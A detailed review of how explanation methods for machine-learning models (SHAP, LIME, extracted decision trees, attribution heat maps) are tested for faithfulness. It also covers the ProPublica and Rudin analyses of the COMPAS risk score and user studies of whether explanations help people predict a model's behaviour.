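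They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 per cent passed the 95 per cent mark. A perfect explanation of these networks would put almost all of its score on the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods, which included LIME. On average, SHAP put 69 per cent of its score on regions that covered 40 per cent of the image.

These averages imply about 3.3 times as much score per pixel inside the region as outside it, so a person looking at such a map might well suspect the right part of the image, although Zhou and colleagues count the result as a failure. The bigger problem is that the results varied a lot with the kind of alteration. The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence, though a network can label an image negative because the watermark is missing. LIME can hide a watermark but cannot add one. SHAP also did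 better with more conspicuous watermarks, which people are most likely to notice without help.

They ran a similar test on beer reviews labelled positive or negative at random. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative, and trained a network that was over 97 per cent accurate. Attention weights, which some people read as a record of which words mattered to a network, put only 8.6 per cent of their total on articles, though articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words.

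Rationale models, which classify a review using only a few words they select from it, did much better. Most selected the articles almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues made the articles informative in only one half of each review, some models also selected articles from the other half. A reader of those selections would conclude that the uninformative articles had affected the prediction.

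### Formulas with exact answers

Zhou and colleagues knew where in the image the useful information was, but not exactly how the network responded to it. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly removed this uncertainty in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025), building on 2020 work by Tritscher and colleagues. They trained networks to compute formulas that combine true-or-false inputs with operators such as AND, OR and NOT. A network that gives the right output for every combination of inputs responds to every change in them exactly as the formula does.

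They measured an input's importance by its degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that must be changed before changing this one makes a difference. For example, surrogate B refuses anyone with a past default or a low income. For an approved applicant, who has neither, changing either entry would lead to a refusal, so each has a responsibility of 1. For a refused applicant with both, changing one entry makes a difference only once the other has been changed, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. An input has a responsibility of 0 if changing it would never make a difference, whichever other inputs were changed first.

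They generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables and gave every network 12 inputs, so some inputs were always irrelevant. They then compared each method's scores with the true responsibilities for every possible combination of inputs. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when both share out the credit in the same way. These are some of the results for formulas with ten variables:

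| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so whether an input pushes the output up or down depends on the other input. Shapley values average over such cases, which is probably part of why they did worse here.

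B-ReX is the researchers' own method, and they designed it to estimate responsibility. Shapley values measure something else, so even exact ones would lose marks. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a salary and either a guarantor or savings, and an applicant has all three. The responsibilities are 1 for the salary and 1/2 each for the guarantor and the savings, so the salary gets half of the total credit. The Shapley values, starting from an applicant with none of the three, are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so they also rank the salary first but give it a larger share.

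The divergence also loses some of the information that makes responsibility useful. It compares shares of credit, so each set of scores must first be scaled to add up to 1. After scaling, the applicant with a default and a low income gets 1/2 and 1/2, and so does the applicant with neither, even though one change would reverse the decision for one of them and the other needs two. An explanation could therefore get a perfect score even if the refused applicant can't learn from it whether fixing one problem is enough.

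The ranking also depends on the measure. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated one of Tritscher's tests, which measures how often a method's top-scoring inputs are exactly the relevant ones. For a formula that joins two XORs with an AND, B-ReX was right 64 per cent of the time, plain gradients 77 per cent and DeepLift 73 per cent. They also assume that no input affects any other, and warn that this may not hold for ordinary tabular data. The assumption would be false for the bank if paying off debt improves an applicant's credit score.

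### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew which features to check, but an engineer who receives a new model may not know that anything is wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert her to a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an x-ray.

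The researchers used x-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To create a faulty network, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm the fault by intervention, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to that class and measured the share it then assigned to the class. They called a network faulty if this share was above 85 per cent, and normal if it was below 10 per cent for every cue and class.

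Both TCAV and the feature attributions could detect the cue when it was easy to see and the researchers knew what it was. They were less effective at detecting the blurred background. The attributions also sometimes indicated that a normal network relied on a cue it did not use.

To imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the cue, the test compared explanations of the faulty and normal networks on images without it. If the two sets of explanations look alike, the engineer has no reason to suspect a fault. None of the methods could conclusively reveal the fault. This is not surprising, because if the image has no tag and the method never adds one, a local explanation contains no information about how the network responds to tags, however faithful it is otherwise. By contrast, LIME revealed the snow behind the wolves in photographs that contained snow.

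They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only the classifier's predictions. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. No type of explanation helped people detect the fault if they hadn't been told about these cues. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

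The result for the informed group is more worrying, because the feature attributions could detect a visible cue by the researchers' own measure, yet people who had been warned about such cues still did not benefit from the attributions. An explanation can therefore contain the right causal information without enabling anyone to use it, and scoring explanations against known answers will not reveal this. However, Adebayo and colleagues tested only one kind of feature attribution on people and did not include LIME or SHAP in any of their tests.

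*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown and argues, more hopefully, that some types may be effective. But an engineer who has only the faulty network has no normal network to compare it with, even if the explanations of the two would differ measurably.

Planted faults may also be unlike the ones that occur naturally. A planted tag is in a fixed place, and the network depends on it almost completely. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner type could affect the whole image slightly, and the network might combine that effect with real signs of a fracture. If natural cues are usually like this, they resemble the blurred background more than the tag, and the results for tags are too favourable.

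Zhou and colleagues suggest that before developers explain a real model, they train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their explanation method finds it. An engineer worried that her model relies on traces left by scanners could add a faint cue across whole images and check whether SHAP detects it. She would learn whether to trust SHAP for that kind of cue, but she would have to think of the cue first.

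## Tests of global explanations, and the COMPAS dispute

While a local explanation only has to be right about one applicant, a global surrogate has to be right about everyone the bank might assess, including groups for whom the network treats the same entry differently. But a global surrogate can help with questions that auditors and courts often ask and that no single local explanation covers, such as whether the network ever uses an applicant's sex.

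### Extracting a tree from a black box

In the mid-1990s Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an early method for turning a trained neural network into a decision tree. According to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), TREPAN queries the network as it builds the tree. It chooses splits based on how well they separate the network's answers and on an estimate of the tree's current fidelity.

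Querying the black box helps because a tree runs out of data as it grows. If 400 patients reach the top of a tree and each split halves the group, each group has only about 12 after five splits. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, therefore generate new data for every split. They fit a probability distribution to the training inputs and start with a tree that gives every input the same answer. To split a group, they draw up to 1,000 new inputs that belong to it, run the black box on them, and choose the split that most reduces the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two inputs drawn from the same group get different answers. They keep splitting the group where this reduction is largest until the tree reaches a set size.

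They compared their trees with CART, a standard method that uses only the original inputs. For yes/no decisions they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For numerical outputs they used the average squared difference, where lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Data | Black box | Measure | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
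| Breast cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Student grades | Random forest | Squared difference | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Neural network | Squared difference | 4.27 | 5.10 |

A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees. On the student grades, which run from 0 to 20, the tree extracted from the forest typically missed the forest's prediction by 0.6 points, and the tree extracted from the network typically missed the network's by 2.1. The same method can therefore give a good surrogate for one model and a poor one for another trained on the same data.

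Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough queries, their tree converges to the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. However, that tree may approximate the black box poorly. Suppose a network approves applicants who have either a guarantor or savings but not both. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and, independently, half have savings. Splitting on either feature leaves half of each branch approved, which does not reduce the impurity. The procedure therefore stops at once with a tree that is right half the time, although a tree with four leaves would match the network exactly.

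A small difference in fidelity can accompany a large difference in performance. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees from a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their tree agreed with the controller on 86.8 per cent of test states and the CART tree on 83.8 per cent. When the trees controlled the cart themselves, theirs earned a reward of 190 and the CART tree 35.6, compared with 200 for the original controller. Fidelity counts all mistakes equally, but a wrong push changes every state that follows, so a few mistakes at the wrong moments can make the pole fall.

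### What the trees were right about

Bastani and colleagues also used their trees to find faults. They trained forests on ten random splits of the data to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included an invalid feature, the time until the cancer returned. They then extracted a tree of only seven nodes from each forest. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees, and at the top of six, so an engineer who saw any of them would know to remove it.

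They had less success with the question of how a forest's predictions of student grades depended on gender. They estimated what they called the overall effect of changing the gender label by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{male}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{female}].$$

This formula compares two groups of students without changing anyone's gender label. If the male students had better marks in other classes, $\Delta$ could be positive even for a forest that did not use gender. To measure the effect of the label, they could have run the forest on each student twice, once with each label, and averaged the differences.

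Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, where $\Delta$ averaged 0.49 grade points, compared with 0.25 in the other three. So even if $\Delta$ did measure the effect of gender, an auditor who got one of the other three trees would find no sign of that effect. A small tree has room only for the features that most improve its overall fidelity, so it is a poor way to certify that a model never uses a particular feature.

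In the longer paper, Bastani and colleagues did compare a tree's answers with interventions on the black box. The black box was a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. One of their questions was whether getting smokers in a certain group to quit would reduce their predicted risk. They computed the true answer from the sign of

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C, do(\text{smoker} = \text{false})] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C],$$

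where $C$ describes the group. The tree gave the right answer to all four questions they checked, and a competing list of if-then rules to three. This is the right kind of test, but it is very small. A surrogate that was right about only 60 per cent of such questions would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. Some of the questions also asked only for a prediction, and the causal ones concerned the direction of an average effect, which might not hold for every smoker in the group.

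Unexpectedly, the tree also classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in the forest and in the data. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The tree therefore represented this pattern in the forest accurately, and it gave the researchers a reason not to use the forest to decide who needs preventive care.

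But another extraction might not have contained the same branch. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees and compared them in pairs, only 52 per cent of corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold with 2,000 samples, and 67 per cent with 20,000. A reader therefore shouldn't attach much importance to a feature's place in a single tree, although the nodes that differ aren't necessarily wrong, since trees with different nodes can still make similar predictions.

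### Regions where the model behaves differently

Poyiadzi and colleagues found that a surrogate of fixed complexity tends to lose fidelity as the region it covers grows. A global surrogate covers the widest region, so it must either be more complex or make more mistakes.

Those mistakes may all fall on the same people. Suppose each open credit account adds one point to the network's score for employees, who make up 90 per cent of applicants, and subtracts one for the self-employed, and that the two groups have the same average score and the same distribution of accounts. The best linear surrogate then adds 0.8 points per account for everyone. It captures 64 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, but wrongly implies that self-employed applicants would raise their scores by opening accounts, when they would do so by closing them. A surrogate with a separate slope for each group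 would reproduce the scores exactly.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calls this share the linearity score. If $g$ is the linear surrogate that best fits a network $f$, the score is

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

A linearity score of 1 means that the surrogate matches the network exactly. Eshbaugh tested separately how well the surrogate and the network predicted real outcomes. On data about medical insurance costs, a network explained 87 per cent of the variation in costs ($R^2 = 0.87$), and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78 per cent. A linear surrogate of the network had a linearity score of 0.92 but explained only 67 per cent.

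Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate missed what made the network better than a linear model. This was inevitable, because a linear surrogate cannot beat the best linear model. Its score, 11 points below 78 per cent, is more surprising. If all the fits were optimal and described the same population, those 11 points would have to come from errors in the network that are a linear function of the inputs. The network's errors total 13 points, so adding a linear correction would raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe. More likely, the surrogate was not the best possible one or the test sample differed from the training data.

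The next experiment is more useful for judging surrogates. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, then tested it and its surrogate on the two ends as well. In this table a lower prediction error is better:

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
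| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At the top of the range, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, though it matched the network no better than before. Eshbaugh stresses this reversal, which matters for predicting house prices. For understanding the network, the drop from 0.65 to 0.289 at the bottom of the range is more serious. A bank that checked its surrogate only on typical applicants would not find out if it failed for the poorest ones.

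### Which features settle the answer

Some recent work reports which features matter across the whole model without fitting a rule to them. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set of features $K$ that largely determines a model's answer. They draw one input $x$ at random and then a second input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on every feature in $K$. The error of $K$ is the chance that the model gives them different answers:

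$$\mathrm{err}(K) = P[f(x) \neq f(z)].$$

This is the average Gini impurity of the groups that $K$ creates, which is close to the measure Bastani and colleagues use to build trees, but the search is different. A greedy search adds one feature at a time and fails when features matter only in combination, as in the guarantor and savings example. Koriche and Bounia instead run the model on many inputs and estimate how much of its behaviour depends on each combination of features. They prove that, with high probability, their method finds a set within a chosen margin of the best one.

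On artificial functions designed to depend on such combinations, their method found the best set in all 130 runs. A greedy search found it in 7 of the 120 runs where the function depended on at least two features. The gap was much smaller on networks trained on nine real datasets, where their method succeeded 246 times out of 270 and the greedy search 211 times. The greedy search's error there was never more than 0.018 above the lowest possible. It took a fraction of a second, while their method took up to 41 minutes on the datasets they report in detail. Hidden combinations are a danger in theory, but they seem to have made little difference on these real datasets.

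For a network trained on German credit data, the best three features were the applicant's checking account status, the length of the loan and her savings, with an error of 0.247. If the bank kept those three entries and redrew the others at random, the decision would stay the same about 75 per cent of the time. This is a causal claim about the model because Koriche and Bounia assume the features are independent, which makes redrawing an entry the same as setting it. The claim could help an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether a longer loan would help or hurt an applicant.

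Treating features as independent can produce impossible people here too. For a network trained to predict reoffending, the best three features were whether a defendant was over 31, whether he had more than two prior offences, and whether he was under 25. Some of the defendants the method generates are therefore both over 31 and under 25. The data came from a dispute about a risk score called COMPAS, but Koriche and Bounia explained their own network. They could run it as often as they liked, while outsiders trying to explain COMPAS did not have that access to the score.

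### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe, keeps the exact formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to public criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to 6,172 defendants assessed before trial. The regression predicts whether COMPAS gave a defendant a medium or high score (5 to 10) or a low one (1 to 4).

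Since it predicts the outputs of COMPAS, the regression is a global surrogate. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, later ran a similar regression on 5,759 defendants. These are the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

| Feature | ProPublica | Rudin and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 (0.069) | 0.521 (0.072) |
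| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 (0.076) | 1.445 (0.071) |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 (0.099) | −1.489 (0.129) |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 (0.011) | 0.155 (0.006) |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 (0.064) | 0.491 (0.068) |

A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other features. That figure applies only to men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new offence. The regression gives a white man in this group a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score, and a Black man a 25.9 per cent chance. If both men are instead under 25 with three prior offences, the chances are 64 and 74 per cent, so the Black man's chance is only 16 per cent higher.

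ProPublica said in its news story that its test had "isolated the effect of race", but the formula in Northpointe's documentation has no term for race. If the documentation is right, changing only a defendant's recorded race would not change the score. Race could still be related to the score through other inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question, for example, about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. ProPublica did not have the answers to such questions, so its coefficient for race may include the influence of any answers that differ between Black and white defendants.

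ProPublica's better-known finding, which does not depend on the regression, is that COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under also produces a gap, of about 10 percentage points, because Black defendants in the data are younger. So a gap in error rates does not show that a score uses race. However, the gap for COMPAS was about twice as large, and age alone does not explain all of it.

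### A different role for age

Rudin objects to surrogates in general, but she built one with Wang and Coker to challenge ProPublica's. They started from Northpointe's documentation, which describes the raw score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as one for education and work. For the general score, they had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items that make up the subscales.

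To find the effect of age despite the missing items, they looked for people with the lowest score at each age. Someone arrested for the first time, with zero on every subscale, should have no points except those for age. These lowest scores formed a curve rather than the straight line expected if age had a linear effect. They fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

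This reconstruction assumes that the inputs contribute separately, that no subscale lowers the score, and that almost every age group includes someone who scores zero on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could not check the last assumption for the items they lacked, but they have good indirect evidence for it. At many ages, several people had exactly the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if their unseen answers added different amounts.

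They then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.572 to 0.562 points and that of boosted decision trees from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica went wrong by assuming a linear effect of age.

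That criticism is mistaken as it stands, because ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands, as did the rerun by Rudin and colleagues, and a model with bands doesn't assume a straight line. But the bands are so wide that the regression treats the median Black defendant, who was 27, and the median white defendant, who was 33, as the same age. On the reconstructed curve, scores at those two ages differ by about 0.34 points. Some of ProPublica's coefficient for race could therefore be an effect of age, but the published figures don't show how much.

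The evidence for a weak dependence on race is also compatible with a racial gap large enough to move many people from one risk category to another. If about half the defendants are Black, as in ProPublica's sample, the improvement in the linear model corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.2 points between Black and other defendants. For someone under 33, being almost four years younger makes the same difference to the score. A gap of this size barely helps to predict individual scores, because scores vary so much among defendants of the same race.

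The two analyses are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with a modest gap between Black and white defendants of similar age and criminal history, and neither can identify its source. The gap might come from the missing answers about work and education, or from public records that describe people's criminal histories badly. ProPublica found that 3.75 per cent of a sample of its records were matched to the wrong person.

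### What would have settled it

Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. Two Northpointe representatives wrote a commentary on the 2020 paper by Rudin and colleagues, who replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

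Even the inputs to the score are disputed. Rudin and colleagues say that COMPAS is based on 137 variables. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, had already rejected that number when other researchers used it. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The subscales that Rudin and colleagues list for the two risk scores contain only 40 items in total.

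Anyone with the public data could, without the company's help, refit ProPublica's regression with age in single years and see how far the race coefficient of 0.477 falls. Rudin and colleagues report how well their models predict with and without race, but not this coefficient. If it fell to zero, the regression would no longer support ProPublica's conclusion. If it stayed positive, the score might use the questionnaire answers or something else related to race, and a regression without those answers cannot distinguish the two.

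To tell these apart, someone has to run COMPAS itself. An auditor could take real questionnaires, change only the age, and compare the resulting curve with the one Rudin and colleagues reconstructed. She could then give every defendant the same answers about work and education and see how much of the gap between Black and white defendants disappears. If most of it did, she would know those answers were responsible, and the remaining question would be whether a court should use them. Northpointe could have allowed such a test without publishing its formula. Publishing a surrogate instead would not have been enough, because a model's owner can supply one that conceals the model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race.

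Defendants need the same access to answer simpler questions. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. To show that, he needed to know what the score would have been with one answer corrected. He could not have learned this from ProPublica's regression or the reconstructed age curve, but Northpointe could have found out by running its program again with the corrected answer.

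## Experiments on what users infer

Suppose Northpointe had given Glenn Rodríguez a surrogate of COMPAS that correctly predicted how correcting his form would change his score. The surrogate would not have helped him if he had misread it. The causal-judgement criterion concerns the conclusions people draw, so testing it means giving people an explanation and asking them questions about the target model. Researchers seldom do this. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21 per cent included any test with users.

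### Snow behind the wolves

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

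Before seeing LIME, 12 of the 27 students mentioned the snow or background, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned the snow and only 3 trusted the classifier. The change is too large to be random, but LIME may not explain all of it. The study had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without LIME, and two of the ten photographs revealed the classifier's reliance on snow on their own. The test was also lenient, because a student could name snow as one guess among several. Nobody asked the students to predict what the classifier would do if the snow were edited out.

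Another of their experiments tested whether people could use LIME to repair a model. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from those about atheism was 94 per cent accurate on posts like those in its training data, but only 57 per cent accurate on websites about the same subjects. Online workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. But again there was no comparison group, so we don't know how well people would have done with a plain list of the classifier's most common words.

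Colin, Fel and colleagues ran the wolf experiment with proper comparison groups in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Their 242 online participants saw five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs that came without explanations. They did this three times. One group saw no explanations. Another saw a sham explanation, a heat map of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the classifier. Six more groups saw heat maps from six attribution methods, which did not include LIME. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so recognising wolves did not help participants predict its answers.

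In the last round, people without explanations correctly predicted 62.9 per cent of the classifier's answers, and people with the sham map 61.4 per cent. Those who saw maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses activity deep inside the network, correctly predicted 84.1 per cent. With about 30 people in each group, their lead of 21 points over people without explanations is uncertain by roughly 8 points either way. Two other methods also helped significantly. This is much better evidence than the original experiment, because the sham map rules out that any coloured picture would have helped by making people look harder.

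The same methods did less well on other tasks. In one, 240 people predicted how a network would sort leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. Those given no explanations were right 70.1 per cent of the time in the first round and 78.6 per cent in the last. Those shown maps of the network's gradients went from 83.2 per cent to 82.4. The maps seem mainly to have helped people learn faster, since the others had almost caught up after 15 examples. When 241 people predicted whether a network would call an animal a red fox or a kit fox, no method helped.

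Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which part of an image affects the network's output, but not which feature of that part matters. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length or their shape. With wolves, the user only needs to see that the map covers the snow. This explanation is plausible, and the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Colin and colleagues also measured how much the network's output fell when they removed the highest-scoring pixels, a common way to test attributions without users. Methods that did well on this test were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

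### Predicting an output and predicting a change

Someone could pass all of these prediction tests without knowing what causes the model's outputs. For example, a person who had learned surrogate A would predict the bank's decisions very well but be wrong about how clearing a default would affect them.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore tested two abilities separately. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input. The second task is closer to the causal-judgement criterion because it requires predicting the effect of a change. It doesn't quite match the applicant's question, though, because the edits often changed several things at once and a program chose them without regard to anyone's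 purpose.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of two networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and another that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students answered each question first without explanations and then with them, giving 2,166 responses in all. As in the wolf experiment, the networks were wrong on half of the chosen inputs.

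Besides LIME, they tested three other methods and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a short rule under which the prediction will probably stay the same. The "decision boundary" method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction, and the "prototype" method shows the most similar example that the network has stored. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first two columns divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

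| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

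Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, the one for LIME on incomes and the one for the prototype method on counterfactual simulation. We would expect about one by chance, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. But the intervals are so wide that most of these results are inconclusive rather than negative. For example, the interval for LIME on the film reviews runs from an 8-point drop in accuracy to a 10-point gain.

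All five methods have positive estimates for counterfactual simulation, averaging about 6 points, which is mildly encouraging. Colin and colleagues object that everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the gain may come from practice. But practice would presumably have helped with forward simulation too, and the average change there was close to zero.

The prototype result is also little evidence about surrogates, because the prototype method is a network that classifies inputs by comparing them with stored examples, and its explanation describes how that network works. The 5.3-point counterfactual gain for LIME could easily be due to chance.

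One film review shows how LIME can mislead a careful reader. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", the network rated the review as negative, although a reader who relied on the weights would have expected no change. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people gave the right answer only 7 times out of 13.

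People can also struggle to judge the effect of a change when the explanation is correct. According to Warren and colleagues, Lage and colleagues found that people who had the rules a system followed could predict its outputs quickly and accurately, but were slower and less accurate at judging whether a given change would alter the output.

### When people can see the whole model

An explanation that is the model itself cannot have low fidelity. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes four preregistered experiments on this case, with about 3,800 online participants. People estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that was a simple weighted sum. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

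The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the two weights came closest. Going by the published test statistics, their errors were about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other groups', which is a large effect. Those who could see all eight weights did worst, even though their description of the model was exact and complete. An accurate list of weights can apparently be too long with only eight entries, far fewer than the million in the applicant's list.

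The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's weights made price estimates closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't see any, even though the bathroom weight might have alerted them to the problem. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again, at about 0.3, when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

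In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but not among people who were given a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For an even stranger apartment, the message reduced the difference, but some of it may have remained. The researchers suggest that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

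People who couldn't see the weights guessed that the model's prediction would be lower than it was, so they seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. As a result, they were less accurate about the model than people who could see the weights, but more accurate about the price. If the experiment had measured only final decisions, they would have appeared to understand the model better. The reverse can also happen, as with the radiologists whose accuracy improved with heat maps that may or may not have been right about the AI. Experiments on decisions can show whether an explanation is useful, but to find out whether people understood the model, we need to ask them about it.

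### "If" and "because"

The psychologist Ruth Byrne and her colleagues have tested whether the form of a correct explanation matters. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 127 people predicted whether an app would judge drinkers to be over the legal driving limit. The app applied a standard formula to each drinker's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. After each of the first 40 predictions, participants saw the app's answer with some text. One group read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Another read causal statements, such as that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback.

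Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the control group 59.0 per cent. The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 points, plus or minus about 3.4, which is three or four more correct answers out of 80. The paper gives the standardised effect as 0.22, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.6. The causal group did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

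Guessing would have got about half the answers right, so nobody learned much about the app. This may be because each explanation covered one change to one person. A user who knows that 3 units would have been fine for John can infer very little about a lighter woman who drank 4 units on an empty stomach.

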